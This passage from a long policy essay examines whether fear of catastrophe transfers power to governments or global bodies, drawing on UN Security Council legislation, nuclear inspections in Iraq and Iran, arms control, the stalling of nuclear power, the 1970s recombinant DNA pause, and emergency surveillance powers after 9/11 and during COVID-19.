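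Countries normally take on such duties by signing a treaty. The Council had long made binding decisions, but they usually concerned one crisis, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. These two resolutions were general, had no end date and applied to almost two hundred countries, although only fifteen had voted on them.

Some international lawyers, including Matthew Happold, argued that the Council had gone beyond its powers under the UN Charter. Pakistan's ambassador objected in 2004 that the Council was too unrepresentative to legislate for the world, although Pakistan then voted for resolution 1540. Stefan Talmon thought, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), that the Council could make general law, but only to deal with a threat to peace and only so far as the threat required.

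The critics were right about permanence, because any of the five permanent members could veto a later Council's attempt to repeal either resolution. The veto that normally protects countries from new global laws also protects those laws once they exist. The resolutions may be the best evidence that a global body can use a frightening moment to acquire lasting powers. The Council has used these powers sparingly since. The clearest case was in 2014, when it required countries to make it a crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group.

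Countries have been much better at reporting on these resolutions than at carrying them out. All 191 members of the UN at the time sent in a first report on resolution 1373 within about two years, and by 2022, 185 of 193 had done so for resolution 1540. But the committee that oversees resolution 1540 has repeatedly found gaps in countries' laws and controls, especially for biological materials. It can offer help and ask questions, but it can't make a country pass a law. The Security Council could respond with sanctions, but it has not punished any country simply for failing to carry out resolution 1540, so the enforcement of rules it made for the whole world is left to each national government.

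### Iraq and the mushroom cloud

The American government also used fear of nuclear terrorism to justify war with Iraq. In October 2002 President George W. Bush warned that the final proof of Iraq's weapons programme might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". Within days, Congress authorised him to use force.

In November 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back into Iraq with wide powers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. He also said that documents about alleged Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain gave up trying to persuade the Council to approve an invasion, and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its bomb programme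 in 1991.

In securitisation theory's terms, Bush's claim had two audiences, and only the national one accepted it. This led to a major war and an occupation, but it did not transfer power to a global authority. The international inspectors supplied evidence against the fear, which was a reason to wait. The case counts against the worry that a global body would exploit fear of catastrophe, although an agency with a larger budget and more to gain from alarm might have behaved differently.

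### Iran after the strikes

Iran was a harder case, because some of the suspicions were well founded. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) tied three undeclared sites to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran also had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs need. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as potentially enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

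On 12 June 2025, the Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

They also ended the inspections at the bombed sites. By November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the sites that had not been hit, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board (IAEA, 2025). But a second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that it damaged nuclear sites too. Grossi told the Board in June that all inspections had stopped in February and had only just resumed, and only at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026).

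By late autumn, Bushehr was still the only place the IAEA had inspected in the previous quarter, and at the November Board meeting the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the enriched uranium is. The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

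Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring was "blaming the victim", according to state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He has a point about how the monitoring ended, but not about why it hasn't resumed. The Western powers say that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return.

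Supporters of the strikes can rightly say that bombs destroyed the machines that made Iran's stockpile, which inspectors had only watched grow. This may have delayed an Iranian weapon by years, but it also left other governments knowing much less about what Iran has. Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT in September (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026) and were still debating withdrawal in November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). If Iran leaves, other countries may conclude that North Korea was wiser to leave before anyone attacked it.

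### Arms control in 2026

The United States and Russia, which have the biggest nuclear arsenals, now share fewer rules on them than at any time in decades. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control experts Lewis and Stein (2026) described reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

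When the six months ended, there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but the American government said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

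Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the text to a decision and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

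That may be too strong, since the treaty stays in force even if its members can't agree on a document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also broke down over a single regional issue. But the regime depends on its members' consent, so they need to think it is worth keeping.

On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought". They promised talks on nuclear risks but did not say how they would limit their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). President Trump had told Fox News that morning that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Putin said the joint statement would not force countries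 to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Past agreements between the great powers helped cut the number of nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and, by Williams's count, 27,000 in 2005. It has about 12,000 today. Governments made those cuts through treaties between two countries and decisions of their own, without a global authority, but they can stop cutting whenever they like.

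### Presidents and the bomb

Nuclear weapons did concentrate power, but in the hands of national leaders. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project became the model for a new kind of American presidency. The project spent about $2 billion while hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. After the war, the secrecy became permanent, with new security agencies and classified budgets, and the president might have to start a nuclear war at a few minutes' notice. Wills thinks Americans came to treat the president as their commander in chief, although the Constitution makes him commander only of the armed forces.

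Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, makes the more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a country can't keep nuclear weapons and remain a real democracy. Under the American Constitution, only Congress can declare war. A conventional war also needs large numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight. Scarry sees both as ways for the public to withhold consent. Nuclear weapons bypass them, because one person can order the deaths of millions and only a few officers need to obey.

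Some of this power came from sources other than the bomb. Presidents had gained a great deal of it during the Depression and two world wars, and Truman sent troops to Korea without a declaration of war, though nobody used the bomb in that conflict. Presidential control of the bomb also began partly as a restraint. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman took the decision away from the generals by ordering that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Britain has had the bomb since 1952 and is still a democracy, so Scarry's conclusion seems too strong, but her description of who can start a nuclear war is accurate.

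Wills's history also fits poorly with the idea that frightened people agree to give up their freedom. The president already controlled the bomb by the time Americans heard of it, so they did not agree to the Manhattan Project out of fear of the weapon.

Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law to stop a U.S. president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. This remedy wouldn't need any international agreement, but Congress has never passed the law.

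## Whether fear slowed civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of fear holding back a useful technology. It grew fast in the 1960s and 1970s and then stalled in most rich democracies, which makes it a good test of the stagnation step. The test is milder than the argument needs, because a reactor accident can ruin a region but hardly anyone thinks it could end civilisation. The industry also survived, with 439 usable reactors worldwide and 80 more under construction in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

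### Three countries and three accidents

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each reactor had been built in a single night. Its figures for three of the countries are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

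| Country | Main building programme | Overnight cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 100 reactors begun from 1967 to the late 1970s, then none until 2013 | $600–900 for reactors begun around 1967; $1,800–2,500 for those begun around 1972; up to $11,000 for those still unfinished in 1979 |
| France | 58 reactors begun from 1971 to 1991, then one in 2007 | Rose by about 2–4% a year |
| South Korea | Fairly steady building since the early 1970s | Fell by about half between 1971 and 2008 |

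On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though nobody was hurt. On 26 April 1986 explosions destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive rain fell as far away as Scotland. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people had to leave the area.

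People in France, South Korea and the United States heard about the same nuclear accidents, but their governments reacted differently. France kept starting construction of new reactors for five years after Chernobyl, and stopped largely because it already had more electricity than it needed. South Korea kept building reactors after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, although a government elected in 2017 planned to phase out nuclear power before its successor dropped the plan. In the United States, the cost of a new reactor had roughly tripled before Three Mile Island.

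### American orders collapsed in 1974

American utilities lost interest in reactors about five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By the end of September 1974, they had put off building 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) reports that they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 and ordered none after 1978.

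Weak demand explains much of the slowdown in nuclear power. Growth in American energy use fell from 7% a year to between 1% and 2%, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. Demand doubles in about ten years at 7%, but takes 35 years at 2%. Utilities that had planned for the faster rate no longer needed the plants they had ordered.

Borrowing was also expensive. *The Promise Fades*, a 1981 Christian Science Monitor article, blamed double-digit inflation, very high interest rates and state commissions that wouldn't let utilities raise their prices enough. High interest rates hurt reactors more than gas plants, because a reactor's owner spends most of the money years before selling any power.

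Some of the apparent rise in costs came from misleadingly low early prices. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $100 per kilowatt in 1963 dollars. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such deals as loss leaders, meant to win the market.

Fear could have raised costs through safety rules and public opposition, both of which were growing before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators often changed the rules when a plant was half built, so the builders had to redo finished work. The accident made this much worse. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says delays increased dramatically and costs "went through the roof" for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. So fear probably didn't start the American slump, but it made the slump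 deeper.

### Can anyone separate the causes?

Lovering and her co-authors conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". If South Korean builders could cut their costs, rising costs elsewhere must have causes other than physics, such as rules, politics or management. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* credits South Korea and China with building the same mature design many times. Two of the cost study's three authors worked for that institute, which promotes nuclear power.

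Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave out interest and that the French data have problems. At 8% interest, a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion ends up costing about $5.9 billion if the money is spent evenly over five years, and about $7.9 billion if it is spent evenly over twelve. Protests and lawsuits raise costs partly by causing delay, so a study of overnight costs will miss some of the expense that fear causes.

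Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke American costs down item by item. Later plants built to the same design cost more than the first, even though builders normally get better with practice. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering work and supervision. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled, mainly because workers got less done per hour. Eash-Gates and colleagues link roughly a third of the rise in that building's direct cost to safety requirements.

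A third is probably too low for the full effect of the rules, because workers also get less done per hour when they have to wait for an inspector or rebuild a wall after a rule changes. But bad management, such as ordering the wrong parts, also slows workers down. France's one recent reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its first budget, even though the government wanted it.

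Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants comes closer to isolating the effect of public opposition. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants were more expensive to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants were not. High interest rates and weak demand should have hurt both kinds of plant, so they probably don't explain the difference. The evidence is only suggestive, since those states may differ in other ways, such as wages.

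### The reactors missing since Chernobyl

The largest estimate of what fear cost comes from a preliminary paper, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They looked at the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly growth in working reactors before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year. Over 38 years, that gives

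0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

They then used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure how haze changes when a nuclear plant opens. In the estimate they relied on, which leaves out China, haze over the nearest city fell by nearly a fifth. They calculate from this that each extra plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life, and all the missing plants together 318 million. If each death from pollution shortens a life by ten years (my assumption, not theirs), that is about 32 million deaths.

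Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the total literally. They could not subtract the harm from accidents at the extra reactors that would have been built, and their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl. Timing is a bigger problem, because reactors take so long to build that those opening in the late 1980s mostly reflected decisions from the 1970s. The calculation implies that the United States lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident.

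The evidence on lobbying is more convincing. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more to candidates for Congress, and members who received such money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power. They did not speak more about health in general, which suggests that they cared more about coal than safety. Lewis had warned that would-be tyrants exploit the fears of their age, but the people exploiting fear here seem to have wanted only to hurt a competitor.

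Fear may also have made nuclear power less safe in one way. Democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running longer, and Makarin and colleagues estimate that older reactors have more accidents.

### Voters, courts and utilities

No global authority slowed nuclear power. In 1971 an American court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, required regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of less than one percentage point, not to open a reactor they had already built. On Long Island, Suffolk County officials refused to help plan an evacuation for the Shoreham plant, which cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

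Germany and Japan provide the clearest evidence that fear mattered, because they shut working reactors. Interest rates and construction costs can't explain the closures, since the owners had already paid to build the plants. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all 17 of its reactors and finished in 2023. Japan shut all 54 of its reactors within about a year, 21 of them for good, and had 15 back in service by 2026.

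Most of the American reactors that closed recently did so for economic reasons rather than because of fear. Owners closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, seven couldn't compete on price, three needed expensive repairs and three closed under agreements with state regulators.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nearest thing to a global nuclear authority, promoted nuclear power. Under its statute, its job is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It strengthened its safety work after Chernobyl, but it could not close reactors and did not try to stop countries from building them.

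Stagnation can therefore happen without a transfer of power to a global authority. This weakens the claim that such an authority is the main threat to progress, but one could still make stagnation worldwide. When Germany gave up nuclear power, China could carry on building. A worldwide ban would have stopped both countries, and nobody could have compared the results of giving up nuclear power with those of continuing to build.

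### Reforms and new reactors

The restrictions in the United States have not been permanent. In 2024, through the ADVANCE Act, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the national safety regulator, to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump set goals of starting construction of ten large reactors by 2030 and roughly quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

The commission has since moved quickly. In 2026 it created a new licensing route for unusual designs and proposed rules meant to let it finish licensing within 18 months. It also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The Union of Concerned Scientists says this would expose workers and the public to more radiation. The commission approved construction of a small reactor in Tennessee after a 14-month review, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's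 *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it approved construction of four more at a Dow chemical site in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

In June the US government also conditionally promised $17.5 billion in loans towards parts for up to ten large reactors (World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026)). In October it outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build eight reactors (World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026)). The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner plans to restart it by 2028 to power a Microsoft data centre.

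However, permits and plans don't guarantee that reactors will be built. Dow says it has not made a final decision to build in Texas, according to August (2026) in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*. Official forecasts put the cost of power from a new nuclear plant opening in 2031 at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour even with tax credits, against 7.7 cents for gas and 5.8 cents for solar. If utilities still build few reactors under more favorable rules, that will be evidence that cost mattered more than fear.

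The earlier slowdown is partly responsible for today's reactor costs, so a restriction can do damage long after its repeal. After decades without a new project, the United States had few experienced builders left, and the two reactors it finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice their original estimate.

A different fear, about energy supplies, has helped nuclear power in Europe. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's decision to reduce its share of nuclear electricity a "strategic mistake". The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment* attributes the change in attitude partly to Russia's gas cuts and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran.

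### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists briefly restricted their own work in the 1970s. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease or spread cancer genes.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it.

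About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976, began relaxing them within three years, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, and a large biotechnology industry followed.

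The pause was short partly because the people who called it wanted to get back to work and had asked for a meeting to decide how. The danger was also fairly easy to study, since researchers could test whether altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory or infected mice. The danger from a reactor is harder to test, because serious accidents are rare and one can cost billions.

The biologists were also lucky that the danger turned out to be small. If an altered microbe had killed people in 1975, the rules would probably have become much stricter. Public fear of the same technology returned later. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few.

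### Fear or harder ideas?

Besides blaming fear for the lack of reactors, Thiel thinks it helps to explain why progress outside computing has been slow since the 1970s, and that this stagnation breeds autocracy. Economic data do show a slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimates how fast American output grew beyond what extra workers, skills and machines can explain. He puts the rate at 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. He argues that growth slowed because inventions such as electricity, running water and the car could transform daily life only once.

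The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested a related explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much progress each one makes, so if growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each one must be achieving less. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

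Thiel's explanation does not easily account for computer chips. Few people feared them and governments hardly regulated their design, yet the average researcher achieved less and less. Progress stayed fast because companies hired many more researchers.

In medicine, both explanations probably apply. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They blamed both cautious regulators and the difficulty of improving on the good, cheap drugs doctors already had.

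American engineers already knew how to build a reactor and the price still went up, so the growing difficulty of finding new ideas does not explain what happened to nuclear power. J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that hostility to nuclear power and other abundant energy held back many other inventions. That is possible, but the direct effect of cheaper electricity would have been small. Americans spend about 2% of their national income on electricity, so halving the price would save them about 1% of it. By comparison, if Gordon's earlier growth rate had continued from 1970 to 1994, output would have ended up about 37% higher.

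France has got most of its electricity from nuclear reactors since the 1980s, but its productivity growth still slowed after 1973, much as it did in neighbouring countries.

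## Emergency powers after September 11 and during COVID-19

Governments took large new powers in 2001 and again in 2020, and enough time has passed to see which ones they gave back. The usual account of why they might keep them comes from Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, which compares government power to a ratchet. Government power jumps in a crisis, then falls only part of the way back to where it would have been without the crisis.

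The ratchet has to be measured against the size a government would have reached without the crisis, because most governments grow anyway. If a government of size 100 grows by 2 a year, it reaches 110 after five years. If a five-year crisis instead pushes it up to 180 and it then drops to 130, the ratchet accounts for 20 of the 30-point increase.

Higgs cared more about what a government is allowed to do than about how much it spends. American federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but was back to about 11% by 1948, so the ratchet effect on spending was small. But employers still deduct income tax from American wages, a practice that began as a wartime measure in 1943. A law can also go unused for years and then be applied to a different emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt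 used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country.

Fear is only one part of the mechanism. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) points out that Higgs also gave weight to ideology and to the limits on government. People get used to emergency measures. Higgs also thought that governments prefer measures whose costs are hard to see, such as conscription instead of higher taxes.

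Sweden built one of the world's largest welfare states without fighting in either world war, which is awkward for the claim that crises expand government. In an exchange at Econlib (2014), one side replied that Sweden had still gone through both crises, and that its government shrank only partly after 1945. A commenter added that some of the main steps towards bigger government, including the American income tax amendment, came before the First World War. Crises therefore can't fully explain the growth of government, and nobody can observe how a country would have developed without one.

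### The phone records of almost every American

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. About six weeks later Congress passed the Patriot Act, with one senator voting against it. According to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), intelligence investigators could previously demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the act let them ask a secret court for "any tangible thing", and they only had to state that they wanted it for a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Congress later required reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant.

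In 2006 the government persuaded the court that the records of nearly all American phone calls were relevant, because terrorists' calls might be among them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting such records since October 2001, on President Bush's orders alone. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

An analyst could start from a suspicious phone number and look up everyone its user had called, everyone those people had called, and everyone they had called in turn. If each person has 100 contacts, those three steps reach up to a million people. In 2012 analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers.

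Hardly anyone outside the government knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' data on a mass scale. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and added, "Not wittingly." Three months later newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that proved that it did. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said Congress had never meant to allow such collection.

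The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, then reviewed the programme. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in February 2014 (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying* reported that the board could not identify one terrorism investigation in which the phone records had "made a concrete difference". The board also thought the programme had no sound legal basis, although two of its five members disagreed.

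Congress had given Section 215 and two related powers an expiry date, originally the end of 2005, and kept extending it. After the disclosures, extensions became harder to pass, and all three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived them but ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular suspect.

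Under the reformed programme, the NSA still received more than 534 million call records in 2017 from orders aimed at 40 targets. In 2018 it found that companies had been sending it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected since the reform. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the programme's cost at over $100 million for the three years it ran. The NSA shut it down, and the legal authority expired on 15 March 2020 after Congress had extended it at least eight times.

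Higgs's ratchet predicts the long delay better than the ending. The government gave up this power almost completely, but only after more than eighteen years, a leak and strong evidence that the power was useless. An effective programme would have been much harder to end. The case also fits badly with the idea that frightened people traded their privacy for safety, because nobody had told them they were giving up any privacy. Congress did approve new powers out of fear in 2001, but the government then stretched them so far that many who had voted for them did not recognise the result.

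### What the lapse left in place

Even after the expiry, investigations that had begun before 15 March 2020 could go on using the old rules. The Department of Justice told Congress that it had used them in a limited number of cases, and that the FBI had not turned to other presidential powers to collect the same material.

The Patriot Act also made it easier for the FBI to demand phone and bank records with a "national security letter", which doesn't require a judge's approval. That change never had an expiry date. Intelligence agencies can also get some information without a court order by buying commercial data about Americans, including the locations of their phones.

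Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, was the most important of the post-September 11 powers that remained in force. It let the NSA use American companies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The NSA also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI could search the collection for those Americans' names without a warrant. The number of targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024.

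Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Many Democrats had also turned against renewal when President Trump made Bill Pulte, a loyalist, temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The surveillance continues because the secret court reportedly approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that such orders stay valid until they run out. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

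Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over, while Wyden was holding out for major reforms. Without renewal, collection can continue only until 17 March 2027.

Congress renewed these powers for years, but because they had expiry dates, supporters had to find a majority each time. When a power has no expiry date, its opponents have to win a vote to end it. The Security Council's anti-terrorism resolutions have no expiry date, and a single permanent member can block their repeal. Expiry dates therefore matter a great deal in the design of a global authority, because they determine which side has to win the vote.

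### What frightened people told the surveys

Just after the September 11 attacks, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011, 40% thought so. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver found in 2004 that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. But people who did not trust the federal government were unwilling to give up liberties however threatened they felt. A global authority seeking similar concessions would therefore need considerable trust from people with no experience of dealing with it.

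*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) was a much larger test, conducted during the pandemic. It collected about 550,000 responses from representative surveys in 15 countries, including China and the United States, between March 2020 and January 2021. People rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with various statements. One was that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights in a crisis to protect everyone's health, and another was about suspending democratic procedures and giving the president or prime minister more power.

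Worried people may differ from calm ones in many other ways, so simply comparing them would prove little. Alsan and colleagues therefore also studied naturally occurring differences in people's exposure to the disease and ran experiments. Their main result is that raising someone's health insecurity by one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average person to someone more worried than 84% of the population, increased willingness to give up liberties by 68–83% of the gap between the average Chinese and the average American.

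Fear could apparently move an American's attitudes most of the way to those of someone living under a one-party state. This is probably the best evidence for the consent step.

The same research gives some reason to doubt that consent would last. In an earlier version of the paper, Alsan and colleagues found that people's willingness to give up rights changed as the pandemic went on, while the link between that willingness and perceived risk stayed fairly constant. So people did not simply get used to having fewer rights, contrary to what Higgs's account might suggest. If the link holds, their willingness should fall when the danger does, though this would matter only if they were still consulted.

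In every country, people with less money or education, and members of disadvantaged racial groups, were less willing to give up rights. They may have had more reason to worry about how the police would use the new powers. A national majority in favour can therefore hide strong opposition among the people most likely to suffer if those powers are abused.

Legal objections don't seem to reduce public support for emergency policies much. In *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis*, Chilton, Cope and colleagues (2023) told some respondents that experts considered certain pandemic policies unconstitutional. This information had its biggest effect in Israel, which was then under lockdown. In China, it increased support for several of the policies. Chilton and colleagues conclude that constitutional arguments may create little public pressure on a government during an emergency.

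All these surveys measured what people said they would accept, and agreeing to something in a survey is easier than living with it. The questions were also about giving power to national governments, so the results don't show that the same people would accept orders from a global body.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

Almost any government can lawfully claim emergency powers. About 90% of the world's constitutions have provisions for declaring a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. They count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014.

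Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The later journal version puts the figure at 75%. These are relative increases. If a democracy had a 5% chance of eroding in a normal year, its chance would rise to about 8% or 9% in a year of emergency, so most democracies would still not erode.

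It is hard to tell how much of this democratic decline the emergencies cause. A democracy already in trouble has more riots and coup attempts, and so more occasions to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may also declare one to do so. Lührmann and Rooney accept this, and describe emergencies as a possible symptom of democratic decline that may also make it worse.

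In March 2020, Hungary's parliament passed a law letting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew the law in June, but the government later declared new emergencies, including one over the war in Ukraine. Yet the Israel Democracy Institute notes that Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy began in 2010, so the pandemic can't have started it. The institute also describes how India's government used emergency measures, followed by a constitutional change, to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2019.

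Politicians can't cause natural disasters, so these offer a cleaner test of whether emergencies weaken democracy. *Storm Autocracies*, a study of island countries by Muhammad Habibur Rahman and colleagues, found that a storm lowered a country's democracy score by about 4% the following year. This suggests that emergencies themselves do some harm to democracy, but much less than the raw comparison implies.

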